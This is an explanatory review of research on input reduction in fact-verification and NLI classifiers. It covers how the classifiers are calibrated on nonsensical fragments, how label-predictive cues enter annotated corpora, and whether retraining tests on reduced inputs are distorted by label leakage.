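Feng and colleagues anticipated part of this result. They argued that temperature scaling fits confidence to accuracy over a whole set of ordinary examples, so it won't necessarily correct the confidence on unusual inputs such as fragments. Guo and colleagues assume that calibration and test examples come from the same distribution. A model can therefore be well calibrated on FEVER's test claims but badly overconfident on two-token fragments of them.

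Fragment length is also a poor measure of confidence, because the reduction loop stops only when the label changes, however low the confidence gets. Temperature scaling never changes which label is most probable, and with two labels it doesn't change the order in which the loop deletes tokens, since it multiplies all the gradients by the same factor. A high enough temperature would bring every confidence on COVIDFACT close to 0.5, and the claims would still shrink to the same fragments. The lengths in the table show that calibrated models kept their labels, but not how confident they remained.

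Kruengkrai and Yamagishi measured how well the models trained with cross-entropy alone were calibrated on fragments. They also tested randomly chosen tokens, using as many as each reduced claim contained.

| Dataset | ECE, full claims | ECE, reduced claims | ECE, random tokens | Accuracy, random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDFACT | 15.2 | 10.5 | 34.5 | 56.9% |
| FEVER | 2.4 | 6.3 | 27.8 | 64.3% |
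| VITAMINC | 4.0 | 8.4 | 23.4 | 62.4% |

The ECE of 6.3 for reduced FEVER claims is too high to come from overconfidence alone. The model labeled 96.2 percent of those fragments correctly, so even with a confidence of 1 on all of them, its average confidence would exceed its accuracy by only 3.8 points. On some fragments, its confidence must therefore have been lower than its accuracy. The same holds for VITAMINC, where the limit is 5.9 points and the ECE is 8.4. The most likely reason is that deleting words lowered the model's confidence while the loop kept its accuracy fixed.

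The loop guarantees that fixed accuracy, which also weakens the comparison. Random tokens have no such guarantee, and the ECE on them was about three to four times as high. The figures don't show the direction of the error, but overconfidence is the natural reading, and it supports Feng and colleagues' view that models don't learn to be uncertain about fragments. On COVIDFACT, the model did worse on random tokens than if it had always answered "refuted". This counts against the idea that it falls back on "refuted" whenever a claim contains little information.

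A model that stays confident after most of its input is removed isn't necessarily overconfident. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that removing 67 percent of the visual evidence lowered a model's confidence by less than 6 percent, and calls this overconfidence. But the error rate at a fixed confidence threshold stayed about the same, so by the standard definition, the model was about as well calibrated as before.

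The same ambiguity arises with images. The three networks that Carter and colleagues tested were, on average, 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points more confident when they were given only a selected 5 percent of an image's pixels than when they were given the whole image. To test whether poor calibration or real patterns in the dataset explained this confidence, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the selected pixels. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi later did the same with reduced claims.

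### Training a model to be unsure of fragments

Feng and colleagues tested their explanation by training their three networks further with the entropy term on fragments. Accuracy on ordinary examples hardly changed, but the average fragment grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words on SQuAD, from 1.50 to 2.20 on SNLI and from 2.30 to 2.87 on VQA. The question about how Tesla spent Astor's money, which had shrunk to "did", now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", and the network's confidence fell from 0.91 to 0.52.

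People also understood the new fragments better, with crowd workers' scores rising from 31.7 to 51.6 percent on SQuAD and from 40.6 to 51.9 percent on VQA. The gains on SNLI were small, and accuracy on its neutral examples fell by about two points. Training on randomly shortened texts of the same lengths did not make the fragments longer, so the benefit depended on using the particular words that had preserved the model's answer. Training that weakened specific cues would have this effect, but such fragments may also simply be harder, more instructive examples of nonsense.

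Kruengkrai and Yamagishi's results also show longer fragments. On FEVER the average rose from 4.1 tokens to between 6.5 and 7.0, depending on the penalty, and on VITAMINC from 2.4 to between 3.9 and 4.3. For COVIDFACT they also counted how often the salient word survived in claims that the model had labeled correctly:

| Penalty | Applied to | ECE | Length | Salient word kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
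| None | | 15.2 | 5.8 | 49.5% |
| Label smoothing | full claims | 9.8 | 5.2 | 40.8% |
| Label smoothing | fragments | 7.4 | 6.1 | 44.7% |
| Confidence penalty | full claims | 7.3 | 4.7 | 38.0% |
| Confidence penalty | fragments | 13.5 | 6.2 | 60.1% |
| Jeffreys | full claims | 6.6 | 5.2 | 44.2% |
| Jeffreys | fragments | 10.6 | 7.2 | 36.5% |

Feng and colleagues' method, a confidence penalty on fragments, kept the salient word most often. In one refuted claim, "Pre-term persistence of igg antibodies" had replaced "Long-term persistence". The model with the ordinary confidence penalty reduced the claim to "term ars", while the model trained on fragments kept "Pre - term persistence infected". But longer fragments did not reliably contain more of the meaning, since the Jeffreys penalty on fragments left the most tokens and kept the salient word least often.

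Kruengkrai and Yamagishi conclude that training on fragments makes models easier to interpret but less well calibrated. There is a good theoretical reason to expect worse calibration. If three quarters of the claims containing "is associated" were refuted, a calibrated model given only those two words would answer "refuted" with a confidence of 0.75. The entropy term pushes that confidence toward 0.5, which trains the model to be underconfident on any dataset where the fragment does predict the label.

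The published ECE figures are weak evidence of this effect, because they measure calibration on full claims. When the penalty applies only to fragments, the loss on full claims is plain cross-entropy, with no direct penalty. That alone could explain why ECE was 13.5 with the confidence penalty on fragments and 7.3 with the ordinary version, though 13.5 is still lower than the 15.2 of the model with no penalty. With label smoothing, ECE on COVIDFACT was lower when the penalty applied to fragments than with the ordinary version. A direct test would measure these models' calibration on fragments before and after the extra training.

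When Gupta and colleagues used entropy training on their meaningless inputs, the share of answers that stayed the same fell to an average of 35 percent, close to chance for three labels, but accuracy on ordinary examples dropped by more than a point on some datasets. They also added "invalid" as a fourth label on MNLI. The model gave that label to 97.1 percent of the meaningless inputs, and its accuracy on ordinary examples fell from 87.3 to 85.4 percent. An "invalid" label lets a model reject a fragment without giving equal probability to the other labels, but it also discards any information the fragment contains about the original label.

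## How do label-predictive cues get into annotated corpora?

A fragment such as "is associated" can predict a label only if its words occur more often with that label than with the others. These links arise unintentionally from how people write or collect the examples, often because the label comes first and someone then has to produce a text that fits it.

### Writing to order

For SNLI, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The true sentence was "There are at least three people on a loading dock". The possible one was that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and the false one was that she is not taking money for them.

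Gururangan and colleagues found these habits throughout the dataset. To write a sentence that had to be true, workers often made the caption vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument", or an exact number with "some" or "at least". For a sentence that might be true, they added a detail the caption didn't give, such as a purpose, a cause or an adjective like "tall" or "sad". For a false sentence, they often used "nobody", "no" or "never", or named an activity that rules out most others, which makes "sleeping" a strong sign of contradiction. "Cat" is also a strong sign of contradiction, probably because many of the captions are about dogs.

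Hypothesis length also predicts the label in SNLI. The median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens, while 60 percent of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailed. Workers seem to have written many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8 percent of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2 percent of the others.

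The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. They included an example caption about two dogs running through a field, followed by a true sentence ("There are animals outdoors"), a possibly true one in which puppies were running "to catch a stick", and a false one that put the pets on a couch. In the finished dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly linked to entailment, and purpose clauses are a sign of the neutral label. Gururangan and colleagues think the example primed the workers. Their analysis can't confirm this, because all the workers followed the same procedure, and "outdoors" would be common in any description of people's photos.

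The hypothesis-only classifier that scored 67.0 percent on SNLI was fastText, an off-the-shelf program. On MNLI it scored 53.9 percent, while always guessing the most common label would score 35.4 percent. The five words most strongly linked to contradiction in SNLI each occur in at most 3.2 percent of the contradictions, so the classifier must have combined many weak cues rather than relied on a few words.

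### Scoring the link between a word and a label

Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

In the earlier example, "officially" occurs in 100 of 1,000 claims. Of those 100, 80 are refuted, compared with half of all claims. If the word and the label were unrelated, 5 percent of claims (0.1 × 0.5) would contain "officially" and be refuted. The actual figure is 8 percent, so the PMI is log(0.08/0.05), or 0.47 with natural logarithms. A PMI of zero means that the word and the label are unrelated, and a negative PMI means that they occur together less often than expected.

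PMI overrates rare words. If "notwithstanding" occurs in just two claims, both refuted, its PMI is log 2, or 0.69. This is higher than the PMI of "officially", even though two claims could easily both be refuted by chance. To correct for this, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count before calculating the scores. "Officially" then has counts of 180 and 120, while "notwithstanding" has nearly equal counts of 102 and 100.

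Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, dealt with the same problem in FEVER by using local mutual information (LMI):

LMI(word, label) = p(word, label) × log [ p(label | word) / p(label) ]

The logarithm equals the PMI. Multiplying it by p(word, label) gives more weight to words that occur often with the label. The simplest alternative was to rank phrases by p(label | word), the share of a phrase's occurrences that have the label, but then any phrase that occurred only once, in a refuted claim, would get the maximum score of 1. LMI gives the highest ranks to phrases that can help a classifier on many claims.

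| Word | Refuted | Supported | PMI | PMI with 100 added | LMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| officially | 80 | 20 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.038 |
| notwithstanding | 2 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

For simplicity, the example counts claims. Schuster and colleagues divided by the number of phrase occurrences in the whole dataset, so their scores are much smaller, but the ranking works the same way.

### False claims made from true ones

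Thorne and colleagues had annotators write true claims based on sentences from Wikipedia and then alter each claim in six ways. They rephrased it, negated it, made it more specific, made it more general, and replaced part of it with something similar or something dissimilar. In the guidelines, "Barack Obama toured the UK" becomes "Barack Obama visited France" after a similar replacement and "Obama has never been to the UK before" after negation. In a separate step, annotators labeled the claims without knowing which sentence each one came from.

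The people who labeled the claims could choose any label, but the way a claim had been altered often determined which label was correct. The procedure started only from true claims, and negating a true claim makes it false, so most claims with a negation ended up refuted.

Thorne and colleagues noticed part of the problem during trials, when most annotators struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not". They supplied more examples and changed the writing tool so that it highlighted any alteration containing "not". Schuster and colleagues later listed the word pairs most strongly linked to "refuted", including these:

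| Word pair | Share refuted, training | Share refuted, development |
|---|---|---|
| did not | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| yet to | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| does not | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| refused to | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| failed to | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| to be | 0.50 | 0.65 |

"Did not" still tops the list. Annotators may well have written the phrases without "not" because of the warning, using "failed to" or "refused to" to avoid the highlighted word. If so, the warning replaced one cue with several others that predict the label slightly better.

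Only 20 percent of all claims in FEVER's training split are refuted (29,775 of 145,449), so even a claim containing "to be", at 0.50, is more than twice as likely as usual to be refuted. In the development split, a third of the claims are refuted, so the shares should be higher there. For "did not", the change in proportions alone would raise the share from 0.83 to about 0.90. Schuster and colleagues found 0.90, so the phrase's association with refuted claims is a valid statistical pattern.

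A claim-only version of BERT labeled 61.7 percent of the development claims correctly, while guessing would score 33.3 percent. NSMN, the leading system in a FEVER competition, used the evidence and scored only 8 points higher.

Some of that success might come from factual knowledge rather than phrasing. BERT learned from Wikipedia, the source of FEVER's claims, so it may have picked up facts that show some of the claims are false. To separate the two effects, Schuster and colleagues trained an older type of network, InferSent, on the claims alone. One version started with GloVe embeddings, which capture how words are used in a large body of other text, and scored 57.3 percent. The other started with random numbers, so its only information about the world came from FEVER's training claims. It scored 54.1 percent, more than 20 points better than guessing.

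GloVe's factual knowledge probably contributed at most the 3-point difference, since pretrained embeddings also help a network recognize that "failed to" and "unable to" are similar. The experiment doesn't show how BERT gained its further 4.4 points. BERT could have used facts from Wikipedia, but it may also be better at using phrasing.

Two-word phrases are short enough to survive in a fragment, but they don't explain why input reduction left refuted FEVER claims as long as supported ones.

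Later datasets had weaker cues. *FEVEROUS* (2021) presents a dataset of claims to check against both sentences and tables in Wikipedia. It measured the link between words and labels throughout annotation, using normalized PMI, and found no strong link. A claim-only classifier scored 58 percent, against 56 percent for always guessing the most common label. However, a classifier could predict from the claim alone whether the evidence was in sentences, table cells or both with 62 percent accuracy, against 43 percent for always guessing the most common answer. In VITAMINC's synthetic part, claim-only cues are impossible by design because every claim has evidence for both labels.

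### A language model replaces one word

Saakyan and colleagues created the false claims in COVIDFACT by using language models to replace words in true ones. One model, trained on COVID-19 research papers, generated 10 to 30 altered versions of each claim. Another, trained on MNLI, scored how strongly each version contradicted the original.

The changes go beyond adding "not". For example, "people" became "mice", "FDA" became "WHO", "improves" became "inhibits" and "the final stage" became "the first stage". Even so, cues could get in through the scoring model. In MNLI, words such as "no" and "nothing" are linked to contradiction, so a model trained on it may give higher scores to altered claims that contain these words. One of the published examples changes "shows positive results" to "shows no results".

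The earlier comparison with the majority label showed that the claim-only model found no usable cue in COVIDFACT. F1 combines precision and recall for one label, and macro-F1 is the average F1 across labels. Always answering "refuted" on the test claims would give an F1 of 81 percent for "refuted" and 0 for "supported", for a macro-F1 of about 40 percent. The model scored 40.0 percent, so it almost certainly gave the majority label, "refuted", to nearly every claim.

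### True and false texts from different sources

Some dataset makers collect false texts instead of writing them. True and false texts then often come from different sources, and a classifier can learn to recognize the source. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined ISOT, a popular fake-news corpus also distributed on the website Kaggle. It combines 21,417 real articles from the news agency Reuters with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Published classifiers often score above 0.98 on it.

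Each article has a subject field. The real articles are all filed under "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and the fake ones under six other names, such as "left-news" and "Middle-east". A classifier given only this field had an F1 of 1.000. The text also contains obvious cues, such as "(Reuters)", which appears in 99.2 percent of the real articles and 0.04 percent of the fake ones. In an ordinary split, 19 percent of the test articles have an exact copy in the training set.

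Removing these cues left the labels easy to predict. Without the subject field, a simple word-based classifier had an F1 of 0.994. When Verma also deleted the agency's name and the duplicates, F1 fell only to 0.981, and deleting the 1,000 most informative words as well lowered it to 0.926. Training on 543 articles was enough to reach 0.933. The classifier was recognizing a style of publishing. Real articles had "said", weekday names and other newswire conventions, while fake ones had "video", "featured image" and "Getty Images". In SNLI and FEVER the strongest cues are particular words and phrases, but in this dataset almost any part of the text shows where it came from.

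Verma also trained classifiers on some subjects and tested them on others, keeping the proportion of fake articles the same. The best word-based classifier fell from 0.991 on the ordinary test split to 0.943 on the new subjects. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, fell from 0.999 to 0.689 because it had relied more heavily on cues that didn't carry over.

On LIAR, a collection of short political statements checked by the fact-checking website PolitiFact, every model Verma tested was less accurate than always answering "real". This result is harder to interpret because LIAR's statements average 18 words and ISOT's articles average 415, so a model that had learned to judge truth in long articles might still struggle with single sentences. The drop between subjects within ISOT is better evidence, although the subjects also differ in where and when the articles appeared.

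### Evidence published after the verdict

Evidence can contain cues as well. Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, trained classifiers on real claims from PolitiFact and from Snopes, another fact-checking website. The evidence for each claim consisted of ten snippets that Google returned for it, without any from the website that had checked it. Each type of classifier came in three versions, which saw the claim, the evidence or both. The table shows the accuracy of BERT, in percent, next to the share of the most common label:

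| BERT's input | PolitiFact (6 labels) | Snopes (5 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 27.5 | 53.3 |
| Evidence only | 35.1 | 53.1 |
| Claim and evidence | 28.5 | 55.6 |
| Most common label | 19.8 | 64.3 |

On PolitiFact, BERT performed best when it was given only the search results, without the claim. Hansen and colleagues point out that searches for "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat" could return the same results, in which case a model that ignores the claim could not label both correctly. They conclude that such models are not learning to reason about claims and evidence together.

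The results are more mixed than that conclusion suggests. For a random forest, a simpler classifier based on word counts, adding the claim to the evidence improved accuracy slightly on PolitiFact (from 30.1 to 31.0 percent) and clearly on Snopes (from 50.4 to 55.0 percent). Every model was less accurate on Snopes than always answering "false", so small differences there mean little. The PolitiFact result for BERT is the strongest evidence, and it needs an explanation.

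Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, found that the evidence in the MultiFC dataset can reveal a claim's label. The researchers who built MultiFC searched for evidence after fact-checkers had published their verdicts. Leaving out the website that checked a claim doesn't remove the verdict, because other fact-checkers may have checked the same claim and other websites repeat their findings. For a claim about a stranded woman's SOS on Google Earth, one snippet from the website Truth or Fiction called the story a hoax.

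Glockner and colleagues searched for such snippets automatically, using web addresses and telltale phrases, and found them for 69.7 percent of 16,244 false or misleading claims. They also read the evidence for 100 of the claims the search had not flagged and found leaks in 32 of them, so the true share is probably above three quarters.

Glockner and colleagues also trained BERT on the snippets alone. It labeled 59.2 percent of PolitiFact claims correctly when the evidence included a leak and 23.0 percent when it did not. Adding the claim raised these figures only to 59.3 and 25.9 percent. The two groups contain different mixes of labels, which could have distorted the comparison, but the effect remained when they tested the same claims with and without leaked evidence.

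A snippet that calls a story a hoax, unlike "is associated", makes sense to a person and is a good reason to doubt the story. It is still a shortcut, because a new claim has no published verdict yet, so a classifier that depends on such snippets would be of little use when someone first needs it.

Dataset makers have found it hard to avoid both problems. Glockner and colleagues reviewed 16 fact-checking datasets. In six, including COVIDFACT, the false claims came from a game or from altering or rewording other text. The other ten used real misinformation, but none had evidence that was both free of leaks and sufficient to justify the verdict.

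### Language models as writers

Language models can write examples faster and more cheaply than crowd workers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) tested whether model-written examples contain fewer label-predictive cues. They gave three models the original SNLI instructions and had them write new hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions and all of its development captions. This produced 133,629 training pairs per model.

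Proebsting and Poliak first checked by hand whether they agreed with the labels on 300 pairs from each dataset. They then trained two hypothesis-only classifiers on each dataset: BERT and Naive Bayes, a simple method that adds up the evidence from individual words. All figures are percentages, and guessing would score about 33.

| Writer | Labels judged correct | Naive Bayes | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
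| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 92.7 | 64 | 72 |
| Llama 2 70B | 89.7 | 85 | 91 |
| Mistral 7B | 83.7 | 80 | 86 |
| GPT-4 | 94.3 | 92 | 96 |

All three models left much stronger cues than the crowd workers did, and the main reason seems to be repetition. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of the total. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" just as often. "Someone" occurs in 4,092 of Llama's hypotheses, nearly all of them neutral. In SNLI, the most frequent of the strong contradiction words was "sleeping", with 1,747 uses in the same number of pairs. SNLI had many writers with different habits, while a single model given the same instructions tens of thousands of times is more like one writer producing the whole dataset.

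The models also produced cues similar to those in human-written hypotheses. GPT-4 used "person" and "outdoors" in entailed hypotheses and added purposes and feelings in neutral ones. A BERT classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses correctly labeled 88 percent of GPT-4's hypotheses, compared with 72 percent of SNLI's own. A classifier trained on GPT-4's hypotheses correctly labeled only 65 percent of SNLI's. GPT-4 seems to have used some of the crowd workers' strategies, but more consistently.

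Some of the words that best predicted the labels came from the instructions' example about the two dogs, where they appear with the same labels. "There" was a sign of entailment for GPT-4, "catch" a sign of neutral for Llama, and "sitting" and "couch" signs of contradiction for Mistral. This overlap makes it more plausible that the example also influenced the crowd workers, although language models are known to copy words from their prompts and may be more easily influenced than people.

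Llama 2, Mistral 7B and this version of GPT-4 date from 2023, so the figures may not hold for current models. Proebsting and Poliak also left repeated phrases in each model's output, which a careful dataset maker could filter out.

### Correct examples in a skewed dataset

Every example in a dataset with an artifact can still be labeled correctly. "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts a caption about dogs running through a field, and a claim that someone "did not" do something can be false. Gururangan and colleagues attribute the problem to the distribution, meaning which examples the dataset contains and in what proportions. If writers had also used "officially" in 60 more supported claims, the word would no longer predict the label, even though the original 100 claims would be unchanged.

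Checking examples one at a time will not reveal label-predictive cues. Thorne and colleagues reviewed 227 FEVER examples and found only 4 with the wrong label, yet a classifier can correctly label most of the dataset's claims without seeing the evidence. Among the datasets that Proebsting and Poliak compared, the GPT-4 dataset had both the most accurate labels and the strongest cues.

Some of the "refuted" claims in COVIDFACT are probably compatible with their evidence, even though the claim-only model could not predict the labels from the claims' wording. When Saakyan and colleagues asked crowd workers about a sample of altered claims, the workers judged that only 76 percent of those above the chosen score threshold contradicted the original.

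## Do reduced claims carry real patterns of the dataset?

A corpus can contain many cues that predict labels even if none of them appear in the fragments. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi therefore tested the fragments directly, by training new classifiers on reduced claims and measuring how well these classifiers labeled held-out reduced claims.

### The retraining test

1. Train a classifier on the original claims and their evidence.
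2. Use it to reduce the claims in both the training and the test split.
3. Give each fragment the true label of its claim, even where the classifier predicted the wrong one.
4. Train a new classifier of the same design on the training fragments, each next to its full evidence.
5. Measure the new classifier's accuracy on the reduced test claims.

The test requires a new classifier. The old one is as accurate on reduced claims as on full ones, but only because the reduction loop preserves its predictions. A new classifier has no such guarantee, so it can be accurate only if something in the fragments predicts the label.

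For comparison, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi also trained and tested classifiers on random tokens, using the same number of tokens for each claim as in its reduced version. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Trained and tested on | COVIDFACT | FEVER | VITAMINC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original claims | 82.7 | 96.2 | 94.2 |
| Reduced claims | 81.4 | 94.1 | 90.7 |
| Random tokens | 74.8 | 79.4 | 72.2 |
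| Nothing (always the same label) | 67.8 | about a third | 50 |

The new classifiers lost only 1.3 to 3.5 points on reduced claims, and they did clearly better than the classifiers given random tokens. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi conclude that the fragments contain valid statistical patterns of the datasets, even though the fragments make no sense to people.

The COVIDFACT result is the weakest of the three. Its test split has only 404 claims, so the 6.6-point lead of reduced claims over random tokens is about 27 claims, and each score has a sampling error of about two points. Reduced claims score 13.6 points higher than always answering "refuted", but random tokens also score 7.0 points higher. On FEVER and VITAMINC, reduced claims lead random tokens by 14.7 and 18.5 points. These leads are far too large to be chance, since each test covers more than ten thousand claims.

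The retrained classifiers were also better calibrated on reduced claims from FEVER and VITAMINC. On FEVER, the new classifier had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3.3 percent, compared with 6.3 percent for the old one on the same fragments. On VITAMINC, the figures were 6.3 and 8.4 percent. A classifier trained on FEVER fragments can therefore be very confident about them and usually be right, so something about the fragments predicts the label. COVIDFACT is again the exception, with an ECE of 17.9 percent for the new classifier and 10.5 percent for the old one.

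### The same test on images

Kruengkrai and Yamagishi took the test from Carter and colleagues, who had used it on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes such as "airplane" and "ship". Carter and colleagues masked one pixel at a time, always choosing the one whose removal least lowered the network's confidence in its predicted class. They kept the last 5 percent of each image, about 51 of 1,024 pixels, and set the rest to zero. Because every image kept the same number of pixels, a new network could not learn anything from that number.

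They tested three common designs of image network: ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16. Each figure is an average accuracy over five networks.

| Trained and tested on | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | 92.52 | 95.17 | 93.69 |
| Selected 5% of pixels | 92.49 | 94.96 | 92.60 |
| Random 5% of pixels | 50.25 | 51.27 | 53.66 |

The results on random pixels show why retraining is necessary. Networks trained on full images scored about 10 percent on random pixels, no better than guessing, but about 50 percent after retraining on such pixels. The pixels contained information that the original networks had not learned to use. The same happened with random tokens from COVIDFACT claims, where retraining raised accuracy from 56.9 to 74.8 percent.

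Carter and colleagues found a similar result on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. An Inception v3 network got 71.4 percent of test images right after training on a selected 10 percent of the pixels, compared with about 77 percent for a standard version that used full images.

People could rarely label the images correctly from these pixels. Four participants labeled 100 images that the networks had classified correctly with at least 99 percent confidence. With 5 percent of the pixels visible, their average accuracy was 19.2 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing and roughly 94 percent for people shown whole images. They may have beaten guessing by using color, since blue often means sky. But the participants saw no labeled examples, while the new networks learned from a whole training set of fragments. The experiment shows that the pixels look meaningless to an untrained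 person, but not whether people could learn to label them.

### Accuracy follows the network that chose the pixels

A second ResNet18 scored only 25.8 percent on the pixels the first had selected, and networks of the other two designs scored 27.5 and 29.2 percent. But new networks of all three designs did very well when trained on those pixels. Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels contain a predictive signal that doesn't depend on the network's design.

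The first column of numbers in their results gives the selecting network's accuracy on the pixels it selected. The other columns give the accuracy of new networks trained on those pixels.

| Pixels selected by | Selecting network | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.48 | 92.49 | 92.53 | 92.47 |
| ResNet18 | 94.76 | 94.88 | 94.96 | 94.88 |
| VGG16 | 93.27 | 92.05 | 92.57 | 92.60 |

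ResNet20 scored 92.5 percent on full images and 94.9 percent on the twentieth of each image's pixels that ResNet18 had selected. ResNet18 fell from 95.2 percent on full images to 92.5 percent on the pixels that ResNet20 had selected. In both cases, the accuracy on the selected pixels nearly equaled that of the network that had selected them.

The same happened on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test images with added noise, blur and other damage. ResNet20 scored 69.4 percent on the full damaged images and 75.1 percent on the pixels selected by ResNet18, whose own score was 75.2 percent.

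The simplest explanation is that the new networks learned to infer the selecting network's answer from its choice of pixels. Removing distracting parts of the image might also have helped, but that alone wouldn't explain why three designs match the selecting network to within about 0.2 points in the first two rows. The match is less close for VGG16's pixels, where all three new networks scored below VGG16 itself.

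As a precaution, Carter and colleagues selected pixels according to the network's predicted class, never the true one, so that the selection could not add information about the true class of misclassified images. The selection could still add information about the predicted class, which is correct more than nine times out of ten.

### How a selection can encode the answer

A toy example shows how this could work with text. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 claims, half of them refuted, and every claim starts with "The", as in "The bridge opened in 1932". Suppose also that no word in the claims predicts the label. A classifier uses the evidence to label 83 percent of the claims correctly. A selector then cuts each claim to one word. It keeps the first word if the classifier predicts "refuted" and the last word if the classifier predicts "supported".

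Every claim with a predicted label of "refuted" becomes "The", and every other claim becomes a word like "1932". A new classifier can be right 83 percent of the time by learning that "The" means "refuted" and anything else means "supported". With one random word from each claim, it would be right 50 percent of the time. The selected words raise accuracy by 33 points even though no word in the dataset predicts the label.

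The true labels in step 3 of the retraining test don't prevent this. The old classifier learned from the training claims, so it probably labels nearly all of them correctly, and replacing its predictions with the true labels changes little. On the test split, a new classifier that recovered every prediction of the old one would score 82.7 percent on COVIDFACT, 96.2 on FEVER and 94.2 on VITAMINC. The actual scores are slightly lower, as expected if the reduced claims carry real patterns, but also if the new classifier recovers the old predictions imperfectly.

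Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, give an exact definition. A selector has no label leakage if, for every possible selection,

p(label | kept words) = p(label | kept words, and the selector chose to keep exactly these).

The kept words should predict the label equally well whether the selector chose them or someone picked them at random. In the toy example, the left side for "The" is 0.5, because every claim contains the word, but the right side is 0.83. Similarly, feature leakage occurs when the selection reveals something about the deleted words.

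Oosterhuis and colleagues illustrate both with two independent features, each 0 or 1, whose sum is the label. Predicting the sum reliably should require both features. Their selector shows only the first feature if both are 1, nothing if both are 0, and only the second feature if they differ. The second feature's value distinguishes the two mixed cases, so all four cases look different, and a reader who knows the rule can work out both features and their sum from at most one visible feature.

 

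They also prove that, for a selector not to leak, the probability of keeping a particular set of words must depend only on those words, not on the deleted words or the label. A single counterexample is enough to show that a selector leaks.

The two COVIDFACT claims about suppressed immunity are an example. Both contain "is associated" and have the same evidence, but only the false claim was reduced to those two words. One claim has "higher" where the other has "lower", and input reduction deleted both words. A deleted word therefore determined which words the loop kept, which is leakage by this definition. The example doesn't show how much of the 81.4 percent comes from leakage.

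### Leakage in practice

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) describe an extreme case in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. They used L2X, a method that trains two networks together, one to select pixels from an image and the other to classify the image from those pixels. On pictures of handwritten digits, the two networks reached 96.0 percent accuracy with one selected pixel per image. The first network was classifying the digit itself and encoding the label in the position of the pixel.

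To detect this, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate network, EVAL-X, on images with a random half of the pixels. EVAL-X learns what pixels reveal about the digit but can't learn the selector's code. It scored 11.4 percent on the single pixels, close to guessing. It scored 86.7 percent on pixels from their own method, which they designed to prevent encoding, so the check doesn't reject every selection. They point out that retraining on the selected pixels would miss the problem, because the new network can learn the code.

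L2X's training rewards its two networks for any code that works, whereas input reduction has no reward for encoding the answer. The L2X result shows that a selection can contain the whole answer, but it gives little information about how often this happens by accident.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how well the choice of pixels alone predicts the label on CIFAR-10. They ranked pixels with standard importance-scoring methods, which are not rewarded for encoding the label in that choice. They then trained a ResNet18 on the masks, which are black-and-white maps showing only which pixels the method had marked. The network reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent on full images.

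A mask can trace the outline of a ship or a horse, so some of that accuracy may reflect the object's shape and not the network's answer. For the retraining test this makes little difference, because in both cases the information lies in which pixels the method chose. Rong and colleagues separate the two sources with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

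I(fragment; label) = I(label; fragment | mask) + I(label; mask) − I(label; mask | fragment)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information in the pixel values once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third term cancels some of the second, but it is zero if the fragment reveals the whole mask. The fragment nearly does this when all deleted pixels have the same fill color.

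Less of the mask can be recovered from text, because the remaining tokens are joined together and their original positions are lost. But the fragment's length is always visible, and broken grammar or stray pieces of words can give more information about the mask.

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024), in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, avoided the problem of shape by building small datasets from logical rules, in which every input was independent of the others and some had no effect on the answer. They tested 12 ways of scoring importance, masked the low-scoring inputs and retrained, and found that the order of the scores can encode information about the class. Their methods included integrated gradients but not the plain gradient norm that Kruengkrai and Yamagishi used, so the finding makes leakage in reduced claims plausible but doesn't show how large it is.

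Researchers who evaluate importance scores now treat this as a known flaw of retraining tests, which they have used on text as well as images. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes how a retrained model learns to rely on the correlation between mask and label. Rong and colleagues proposed filling each deleted pixel with a noisy average of its neighbors, which makes the mask hard to detect. According to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), this method doesn't remove every distortion.

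### What the random tokens control for

Kruengkrai and Yamagishi describe the random tokens only as "randomly sampled with the same length as the reduced claim". They seem to have drawn the tokens from the claim itself, but they don't specify this or whether the tokens kept their original order. If the order changed, some of the advantage of reduced claims may come from word order.

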